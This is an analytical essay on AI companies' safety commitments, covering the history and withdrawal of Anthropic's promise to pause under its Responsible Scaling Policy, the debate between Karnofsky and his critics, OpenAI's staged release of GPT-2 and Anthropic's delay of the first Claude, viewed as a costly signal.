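Karnofsky concludes from these experiences that a public safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was difficult enough to require a serious effort across the company, and staff could see a way to reach it. The security goal was either achievable but not very ambitious or ambitious but out of reach, depending on who interpreted it. He compares this to running a race, where he would run faster trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record.

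The original RSP had instead based its goals on what safeguards would make the risk low. Karnofsky had supported this, partly because he assumed companies would object to anything they couldn't do. He now thinks an unreachable goal leads people either to gamble on unlikely solutions or to make small improvements and hope the deadline never comes. He thinks it also pressures them to conclude that a model isn't dangerous enough to trigger the requirement. If he is right, a measure can be half-committed from the day a company adopts it, because the company has promised more than it can deliver.

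His distinction is hard to apply because companies often can't tell in advance which goals are achievable. Karnofsky says only that resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be achievable. A more serious weakness is that an achievable goal may not be enough to make a model safe, and a company that chooses its own targets has an incentive to call one unrealistic when it is merely expensive. Karnofsky accepts that the new policy can't force a company to choose good goals. He expects outsiders to compare companies' published plans and results and to press the weaker companies to improve.

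He also wants companies to check that a goal will still seem worthwhile if circumstances change, since an achievable target can divert people from something more important. The work on protecting weights may be an example. The RSP's later levels would also have required the most in this area, because people generally understood them to include protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to achieve that in time without pausing or drastically slowing development.

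## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic promised in its original RSP to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. The promise stood from September 2023 until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with one that did not contain it. The old policy had never forced a pause, so the promise was never seriously tested.

### An if-then promise

Anthropic (2023) presented the first version as a "public commitment" to a framework that would evolve over time. The policy dealt with catastrophic risks, meaning harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model became dangerous enough in a particular way, Anthropic had to put matching safeguards in place. If it couldn't do so in time, it would stop training more capable models, delay releasing them, or both.

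Suppose tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the filters and security controls needed another six months. Anthropic would have had to wait, even if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime.

Anthropic presented this commitment as one that did not depend on what competitors did. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

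The promise was least specific about the safeguards that would be hardest to provide. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in later. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had expected some of the later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by hostile states, to be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that by the time they were needed, the danger would be obvious and governments would help, yet it had promised to act alone.

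### How the escape clause grew

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommended an escape clause when it introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. Under the clause, a company could continue its work if other developers posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried every other way of stopping them. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, quotes the passage in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

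The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was stricter. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 2, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. It applied if any frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

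This changed the nature of the promise. A critic writing as aysja pointed out in the comments on Karnofsky's essay that the first version had rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. From October 2024, the policy included that excuse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two less visible changes from 2025. In March the company dropped a commitment to work out its tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Then on 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it stopped requiring the ASL-3 security controls to work against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that an amateur was more likely to get dangerous help through a universal jailbreak than through an employee stealing the weights. That is plausible,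 but relaxing a requirement so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

Even after these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic withdrew its promise in 2026 under its general power to amend the policy, which did not require it to declare that AI had become dangerous. It did not use the escape clause, which was meant for a situation where a less careful competitor had reached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened.

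### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

The table compares the last version of the old policy with version 3.0, drawing mainly on Williams and Freund's analysis.

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No general promise; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
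| Theft of weights by hostile states | A stricter security standard for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written safety case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | No requirement until a model could double the pace of AI progress |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Removed, without explanation |
| Sabotage by a model | No separate category | A category of its own |
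| Public information | Key results of tests and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had in place. What it gave up were promises about safeguards it had not yet built.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it has done at least as well. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, the situation that worried Anthropic enough to rewrite the policy.

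Some press reports made the change sound smaller than it was. The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. That condition is closer to the old policy's escape clause, whereas under the new policy Anthropic may reach a dangerous threshold first, as long as it isn't far ahead.

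The Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its public models, and from internal models if they pose significantly greater risks, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because other companies are just as dangerous, it must compare itself with them and describe what it has done to bring about regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the board's members, must also approve the report. The reports preserve some of the openness that the escape clause would have required. But Williams and Freund note that companies are already expected to provide broadly similar information under California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice, so Anthropic might have had to produce much of it anyway.

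The Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, and not as hard commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic had met one of the first goals by launching a set of experimental security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October it met another, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goals and judged its own success.

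Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Without such a request, the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction, but no longer entitles all staff with regular clearance to see a completely unredacted report. It requires only that at least 200 staff can see one.

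None of these revisions restored a general promise to pause. In a follow-up to his first post on the new RSP, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain" it causes. He cares about business pain because he worries about how people react when a very expensive rule makes a company only slightly safer, not because he values profits for their own sake.

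Much of the compliance work falls on the employees who care most about safety, so a bad rule takes them away from more useful projects. Other staff may consider the rule unreasonable and try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose. A broad range of people may also come to dislike RSPs and safety work in general. Karnofsky concludes that a company should make a rigid commitment only if it is confident that the commitment will still be a good idea years later. He thinks such confidence is rare in AI.

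Anthropic's records contain a small example of staff following a rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. The first RSP required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that the delay had improved the tests. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

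Karnofsky has less evidence for the backlash. He doesn't name a customer, lawmaker or employee who turned against safety work because the RSP was too burdensome. He does predict that companies that adopt such promises only to look good will abandon them as soon as they become expensive. He thinks RSPs and "safety people generally" will lose credibility as a result, because the public will find the promises unreasonable once it understands them. This comes close to saying that half-committed measures discredit safety work, but he puts more blame on the size of the promise than on the company for breaking it.

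Karnofsky also argues that the promise to pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to stop or slow down, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not that capable, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

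The public record is consistent with this. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of doing an entry-level researcher's job. It admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that the model had reached it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required only a written safety case, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The thresholds that could have led to a pause were higher and probably no easier to assess, and the consequences of crossing them were much greater. Two weeks later Anthropic's new policy removed the entry-level threshold.

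Karnofsky's last argument is that a lone pause would probably not alarm anyone. He describes a wide "grey zone" between the point where a company can no longer show that a model is safe and the point where it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic has been in this zone on biological weapons risk since May 2025. The old policy would have required a pause near the start of the zone, when the evidence of danger was still weak.

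He expects that most people would have seen a lone pause by Anthropic as crying wolf. The company would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He adds that a company has more influence when it proposes a general halt from a winning position. He doesn't rule out a future lone pause and has written a private document on when one might make sense. His argument is a forecast of how people would react, and he offers no example of a company that paused and lost credibility.

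### What the critics object to

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic should stop developing more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he considers the old RSP unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both men still think Anthropic broke a promise and should lose trust as a result.

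Their best evidence is what Anthropic's staff had told people. Habryka says employees assured him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses when he sailed past the Sirens. He also points to a written exchange in which someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

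Hubinger said in 2026 that he had been defending the clarity of the conditions, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

Anthropic's defenders have largely conceded this point. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks Hubinger's comment was a bad example for Habryka to choose, but agrees that the policy's early text and many staff statements suggested a much firmer commitment than the company delivered. He says this showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own. The RSP said from the beginning that it would change, but that doesn't excuse employees who told people it was binding.

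Critics also say people made important decisions because of the promise. Ruben Bloom recalls that Anthropic employees justified their work to him in 2022 by saying the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic did push it, the RSP became the new reason to trust the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, says the company and its staff used the RSP to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate.

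Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in such claims but is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who relied on it. Thomas says the RSP definitely played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than the talk about not pushing the frontier. This establishes that some people relied on the promise, but nobody in the debate estimates how many did, or how many would have chosen differently.

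Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that people need to be able to rely on commitments when they are hard to keep. One commenter compared the RSP to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack would do no good, but a threat to retaliate can prevent the attack, provided the other side believes it. Similarly, a credible promise to pause might have changed how competitors behaved, so showing that a pause would be unwise once a race is under way is not enough to justify withdrawing the promise.

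Karnofsky replies that some companies close behind the leaders would see Anthropic's pause as an opportunity. If so, even a credible promise would not have deterred them. This is a good reason to drop the promise now, but a weaker defence of having made it. Habryka says he repeatedly warned Anthropic's staff that they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers in time, and that nearly all of them dismissed the warning. Karnofsky also doubted they could if powerful AI arrived very soon, but he supported the goal in the hope that companies could "figure something out" later. He says he would have designed a much less ambitious policy if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

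Other critics object to Anthropic treating a lack of political support as outside its control. One commenter argued that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped to create the problem by dismissing a pause in his essays. An Anthropic employee replied that the company had supported regulation, funded political groups that favour it and opposed attempts to block state laws. Williams and Freund give the company some credit for this but think it has done too little, given its own reasoning. If it dropped its promise because only regulation can solve the problem, it should be campaigning hard for regulation.

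Williams and Freund, who wrote for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but in their own names, have mixed views of the new policy. They disliked it at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or admitted that it wasn't going to pause. Using the escape clause would have given it an incentive to play down how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer the admission, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

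They also identify promises that Anthropic could easily have made but didn't. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Karnofsky's argument about business pain doesn't explain these omissions, because neither promise would have put Anthropic far behind its competitors.

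### Too much commitment or too little

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic promised too much, while his critics think it was never committed enough. Both can be right, because the promise was very large and the company had done little to back the most difficult part of it. It had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards in any detail, no outsider could enforce the pause, and the board could change the policy at will. A company that promises to pause alone but isn't prepared to fall behind its competitors has less resolve than its goal requires. By that standard the promise to pause was half-committed, even though other parts of the RSP had strong support.

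A smaller promise would have spared Anthropic the embarrassment of breaking its word, but it might have been too weak to keep the company's models safe. The original RSP had the merit of starting from what safety would require. Karnofsky's argument shows that Anthropic couldn't meet that standard alone without sacrifices it was unwilling to make, but not that the standard was too high.

Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is the most persuasive part of his case, but it also supports a different solution. Judgement was distorted because a pause would have been expensive and the company decided for itself whether it had to pause. Anthropic removed most of the expense and kept assessing itself, when it could instead have handed the decision to someone else. aysja argues that when a company admits that the threat of a pause puts pressure on its judgement, people should question whether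 it can govern itself at all. Karnofsky replies that people in every organisation feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this alone is not a failure of governance.

Karnofsky wants outside reviewers but says few are suitable. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them, which creates conflicts of interest. An unreasonable reviewer could also do a lot of damage, because Anthropic could not defend itself without revealing confidential information. These are real difficulties in 2026, but the company had been assessing itself since 2023 and could have started looking for reviewers earlier.

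Some of the old pressure may also remain. Both surviving promises to delay depend on whether a model is "highly capable", and Anthropic still decides that. It has revised the definition twice since February. In July it specified that the overall pace of AI progress must rise sharply for a model to meet one part of the test. If AI sped up research dramatically while other factors slowed it by the same amount, that part would not be met, although a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers would still count. Anthropic explains the change and says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", but a company close to the threshold has much to gain from a narrow definition.

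Another disadvantage of removing fixed triggers is that it could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR described this worry to *Time* magazine, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, though he liked the new emphasis on public risk reports. A report every few months can describe a gradual increase in danger, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

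No company has tried a fuller version of the promise, with outside judges and a regulator behind it, so the closest comparison is the nuclear industry's safety institute. But the regulator behind that institute had power over every company, whereas Anthropic would have paused only its own work.

### The RSP's influence on companies and laws

Apart from the pause, the RSP achieved a good deal. It pushed Anthropic to build its ASL-3 safeguards, and it made weakening them awkward in a way that didn't depend on the threat of a pause. Karnofsky reports that when staff consider changing the filters or exempting a customer, someone often points out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

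OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. They describe these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic claims more cautiously that the frameworks helped to inform such measures. The timing and the resemblance support this claim, but neither source traces how lawmakers reached their decisions, and other companies and advisers may have influenced the legal requirements just as much.

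The new laws mostly left out the if-then promise itself. Karnofsky observes that a large part of them is a requirement to have something like an RSP, but that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. One commenter disagreed and pointed to the EU code of practice, under which companies agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. That resembles the old promise, although the companies still judge the risks themselves.

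Karnofsky believes governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz thinks this counts against dropping the promise, because a law requiring a pause becomes less likely if a leading company stops promising one. Karnofsky answers that regulators might instead conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies. He thinks that conclusion is true and would rather they reached it.

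Habryka thinks the whole approach was a mistake. He says much of the AI safety field spent 2024 and 2025 developing tests and conditional promises when it should have been urging governments to slow AI down. He guesses that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding went into such plans. He argues that the most promising bill, California's SB 1047, would have made developers liable for harm and didn't depend on such tests. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

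Karnofsky replies that direct attempts to slow AI down have had even less success, and that tests for dangerous capabilities are useful without any promise to pause. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, says it has hired only a handful of people who were already working full-time on technical safety. Habryka later lowered a related estimate of how much of Anthropic's safety work the RSP had determined, from most of it to about 15 to 20 per cent. All these figures are guesses by people who know the field, and the size of Habryka's revision suggests they are rough.

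As a basis for stronger rules, the RSP was a useful first step. It gave legislators a type of document they could require and companies some practice in writing one, but it did not give them an example of a company accepting a pause.

### Who lost trust

The withdrawal reduced trust in Anthropic among people who follow AI safety closely. The journalist Garrison Lovely called self-regulation a "farce". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute mocked Anthropic for asking people to trust its promises in 2024 and dropping them in 2026. One reader of Mowshowitz's post had stopped taking the company's statements at face value. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, said he had never believed in the RSP and asked people to remember that he had been right.

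These reactions differ from the backlash Karnofsky feared, in which people would turn against safety policies that were too burdensome. The people who complained wanted more safety, and they were angry that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Several concluded that voluntary promises are worthless and that governments must regulate. They lost faith in Anthropic and in self-regulation, but still thought safety work was needed.

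The same reader complained that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had always taken safety less seriously. If other companies notice this, they may decide that it is safest to promise little. That would harm safety work, though the harm would come from how people react to broken promises rather than from a loss of public support.

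There is no good measure of what the wider public thought. Mowshowitz says nearly all mainstream coverage described the change as Anthropic walking back its central safety promise. Neither he nor Karnofsky cites surveys from before and after the change, and a survey would have been hard to interpret because of a separate dispute over military use of Claude. The Indian Express reported that on the day Anthropic announced the new policy, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on such use. Some of those criticising Anthropic over the RSP, including Mowshowitz and Lovely, praised it for refusing.

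The evidence about competitors is also limited. Critics feared that other companies would follow Anthropic's example, and Williams and Freund were concerned that these companies would weaken their promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Karnofsky thought there was little to lose, because he didn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company pause for long. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their promises, which fits what the critics feared but doesn't show that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

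In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Withholding a model from the public is a smaller step than stopping its development. Whether this pause meets Mowshowitz's test depends on how long it lasts and how much business Anthropic loses.

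## Holding back a finished model: GPT-2 and the first Claude

AI companies had held back finished models long before Anthropic's pause of November 2026. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019, and Anthropic kept the first version of Claude from the public for at least half a year in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI gave up little money and drew ridicule. Anthropic may have given up the lead in a very large market, and many people who worried about AI trusted it more afterwards.

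### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continued whatever text a user gave it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it made mistakes such as describing fires that burned under water. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

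In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give other researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI also hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study in when to publish work that others could misuse. Biologists and computer security researchers had long debated this question, and OpenAI thought AI researchers would eventually need norms of their own.

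### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for problems after each. The table gives the size of each version in parameters (weights).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
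| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

Meanwhile OpenAI gave outside researchers private access to the larger versions. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the August version and the full model as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

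OpenAI also built a program to detect GPT-2's writing. It was about 95 per cent accurate, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

So people could misuse the model, and misuse would be hard to police. But in November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, while acknowledging that it could not know about every threat.

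### How others reproduced the model

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its six-month review. None had yet released a full-size model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released one before OpenAI did. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate. The students wanted to show that replicating them no longer took a rich, elite laboratory, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

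OpenAI kept GPT-2's training dataset private but explained that it had chosen web pages linked in Reddit posts that received at least three points from other users. This made it easier for Gokaslan and Cohen to build a public substitute, OpenWebText. By 2023 people were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

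Replication still took effort. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, describes at length how confusing Google's documentation and error messages were. But obstacles like these delay people by weeks or months, and they tend to shrink. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). OpenAI had never withheld that version, but the price shows how soon a secret model can become cheap to reproduce.

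### Preventing misuse or setting a norm

If OpenAI's main aim was to prevent misuse, the delay probably achieved little. From August, anyone could download a model whose writing people found almost as credible as the full model's. If propagandists had been waiting for such a tool, some would probably have used it, and OpenAI would have had a fair chance of noticing. The lack of known misuse therefore suggests that few people wanted to misuse the model in 2019, though the delay may still have stopped a few.

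By this standard, staged release also looks half-committed. OpenAI published a paper and a description of the dataset alongside its warning, which a company determined to keep the capability from bad actors would not have done. More secrecy might have delayed replication for longer, but it would also have harmed science more.

The choice to publish makes more sense if OpenAI mainly wanted to establish a habit of cautious publication, since researchers can't debate a model they have never heard of. The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI kept holding back GPT-2 even after other developers released larger language models after August, when doing so could no longer keep much from anyone. OpenAI said it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

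Other developers copied the staged release for a while. The company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, explicitly adopted similar approaches. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a smaller version of its own text generator, about the size of the versions others had made public. These examples come from OpenAI's own review, but they are too specific to be mere self-praise. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

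OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 started a lasting debate about publication, but others followed its example only temporarily. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) credits the staged release with drawing attention to the link between release and misuse, but hundreds of models have since come out under many different policies. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released openly in August 2022. Meta released its LLaMA language models in March 2023, and their weights quickly leaked.

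### Ridicule and its effects

Many AI researchers mocked OpenAI for overstating the danger or seeking publicity. People still remember GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that doesn't appear in the announcement. Brown University's article, for instance, describes OpenAI as "saying it was too risky" to publish the data and code, but the company had said that it had concerns and might be wrong.

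The decision also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that developers had to consider how people might misuse a model before releasing it. The essay rejected the comparison with Photoshop because faking media had never been so easy and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

GPT-2 is the closest historical match for the "crying wolf" that Karnofsky fears if one company pauses alone. OpenAI warned of harm and held back the full model, and the harm did not visibly arrive. The match is imperfect because OpenAI described possible misuse without confidently predicting it. A warning can also be reasonable even if nothing happens, just as a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain is not wrong on a dry day. But few people seem to have remembered OpenAI's uncertainty, and a company can't count on its audience to remember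 such caveats.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, has since become more cautious about such warnings. In 2024 remarks about GPT-2, which Willison quotes, he warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present. He worried that governments rarely give up powers once they have them. But he still supported the announcement's proposal that governments systematically monitor AI's effects and progress.

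### When Claude was ready

The main facts of Anthropic's delay are well documented, though sources differ slightly on the dates. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training of the first Claude to the spring of 2022. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *Time*, says the company finished it that summer. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which by Perrigo's account was about three months after Anthropic decided to hold Claude back. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

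Anthropic's explanation has become more specific over time. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had decided to prioritise using Claude for safety research over releasing it, and that it had since begun to release Claude because the gap with the best public models had narrowed. In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating new ones.

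Dario Amodei later put the point more directly, telling Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. On a podcast in 2026, he said he had feared an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build them safely. These explanations are compatible, but all of them date from after ChatGPT's success. They would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's motives if the company had published them in the summer of 2022.

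### What the delay cost

ChatGPT set off a rush of interest and investment in AI. Anthropic, which had about 50 employees at the time, might have been at the centre of it. NDTV reported that Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. Any such figure depends on how Claude would have done if Anthropic had launched first. It might have become as popular as ChatGPT did, or it might have appealed to fewer people. Anthropic might also have lacked the computing power to serve millions of users, and OpenAI, with far more money, could have overtaken it within months. Nobody can know which would have happened, so the loss could plausibly be very large or fairly small.

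Anthropic also gained something from waiting. Many people in AI safety saw the delay as a sign that the company valued safety above money and fame, and Perrigo reports that they found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings. By 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, and its executives listed its reputation for safety among the reasons it would stay competitive. The reputation may have recovered part of what the delay lost. (Perrigo discloses that Salesforce, whose chief executive Marc Benioff owns *Time*, has invested in Anthropic.)

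The benefit to everyone else is just as uncertain. Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months. This is about right if an earlier release of Claude would have started the same race roughly three months sooner. But one participant in an online discussion guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because somebody there had seen or heard of a demonstration of Claude. If so, Claude influenced a competitor even while it was private. The participant offered this as one hypothesis among many, and it is little more than a rumour.

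Anthropic held back the first Claude to avoid starting a race, but a race started anyway. This was hardly a half-committed measure, since the company withheld the model completely until a competitor launched a similar one, and ChatGPT would still have been available if Anthropic had waited longer. The plan failed because it depended on other companies, whose products could replace the one Anthropic withheld.

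### Why a sacrifice can make a promise believable

Any company can say it cares about safety, so the statement reveals little. Giving up something valuable is better evidence, because a company that didn't care would be less willing to do it. Political scientists and economists call this a costly signal.

Suppose withholding a model loses a company *C* in profits but earns it *R* through a better reputation. A company that wants to avoid a race also values the delay itself at *V*. It will wait if *V* + *R* is greater than *C*, whereas a company that cares only about profit will wait only if *R* is greater than *C*. When *C* is between *R* and *V* + *R*, only the company that wants to avoid a race will wait, so the delay distinguishes the two.

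For example, suppose that waiting loses a company $1 billion in profits but improves its reputation by the equivalent of $300 million, and that the careful company values avoiding a race at $900 million. The careful company comes out $200 million ahead by its own standards, while the profit-seeking one would lose $700 million by imitating it. If the gain in reputation rose to $1.2 billion, both would wait, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. A reputation for safety is therefore a better guide to a company's motives when it is worth less than the profits lost in earning it.

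CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied this idea to AI. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to keep its word. CSET distinguished four ways to create that price:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
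- Sunk costs: paying at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Instalment costs: accepting a price that falls due in the future, such as continuing checks on AI systems.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start but possibly recovering the money later, for example by investing in models that are easier to understand.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was a case of tying hands. It required no immediate sacrifice, but the company lost trust when it withdrew the promise. With the Claude delay, Anthropic instead gave up potential customers for as long as it waited. The CSET researchers classed this as an instalment cost. They argued that Anthropic accepted the losses to promote responsible norms in the industry and did not expect to recover them through a larger market share.

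The report discussed the delay alongside the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4. A system card describes a model's tests, abilities and risks. Writing one takes staff time but doesn't keep a product off the market, so even a careless company could publish one.

According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the CSET researchers wrote that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage. On this view, the signal could succeed even though the race went ahead, because it was meant to let others judge what Anthropic would give up, and they could do that whatever OpenAI did next. ChatGPT's success arguably made the signal clearer by showing how valuable an early launch could be.

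There are two reasons to discount the signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term *fakeability* for how easily a company can appear to take an action without taking it. A company could claim it withheld a model for safety when the model wasn't good enough to sell. Anthropic did have a capable model, but outsiders can't check how close it was to being a usable product in the summer of 2022. Amodei also didn't know that a chatbot would become so popular so fast, so the sacrifice may have seemed much smaller to him then than it does in hindsight.

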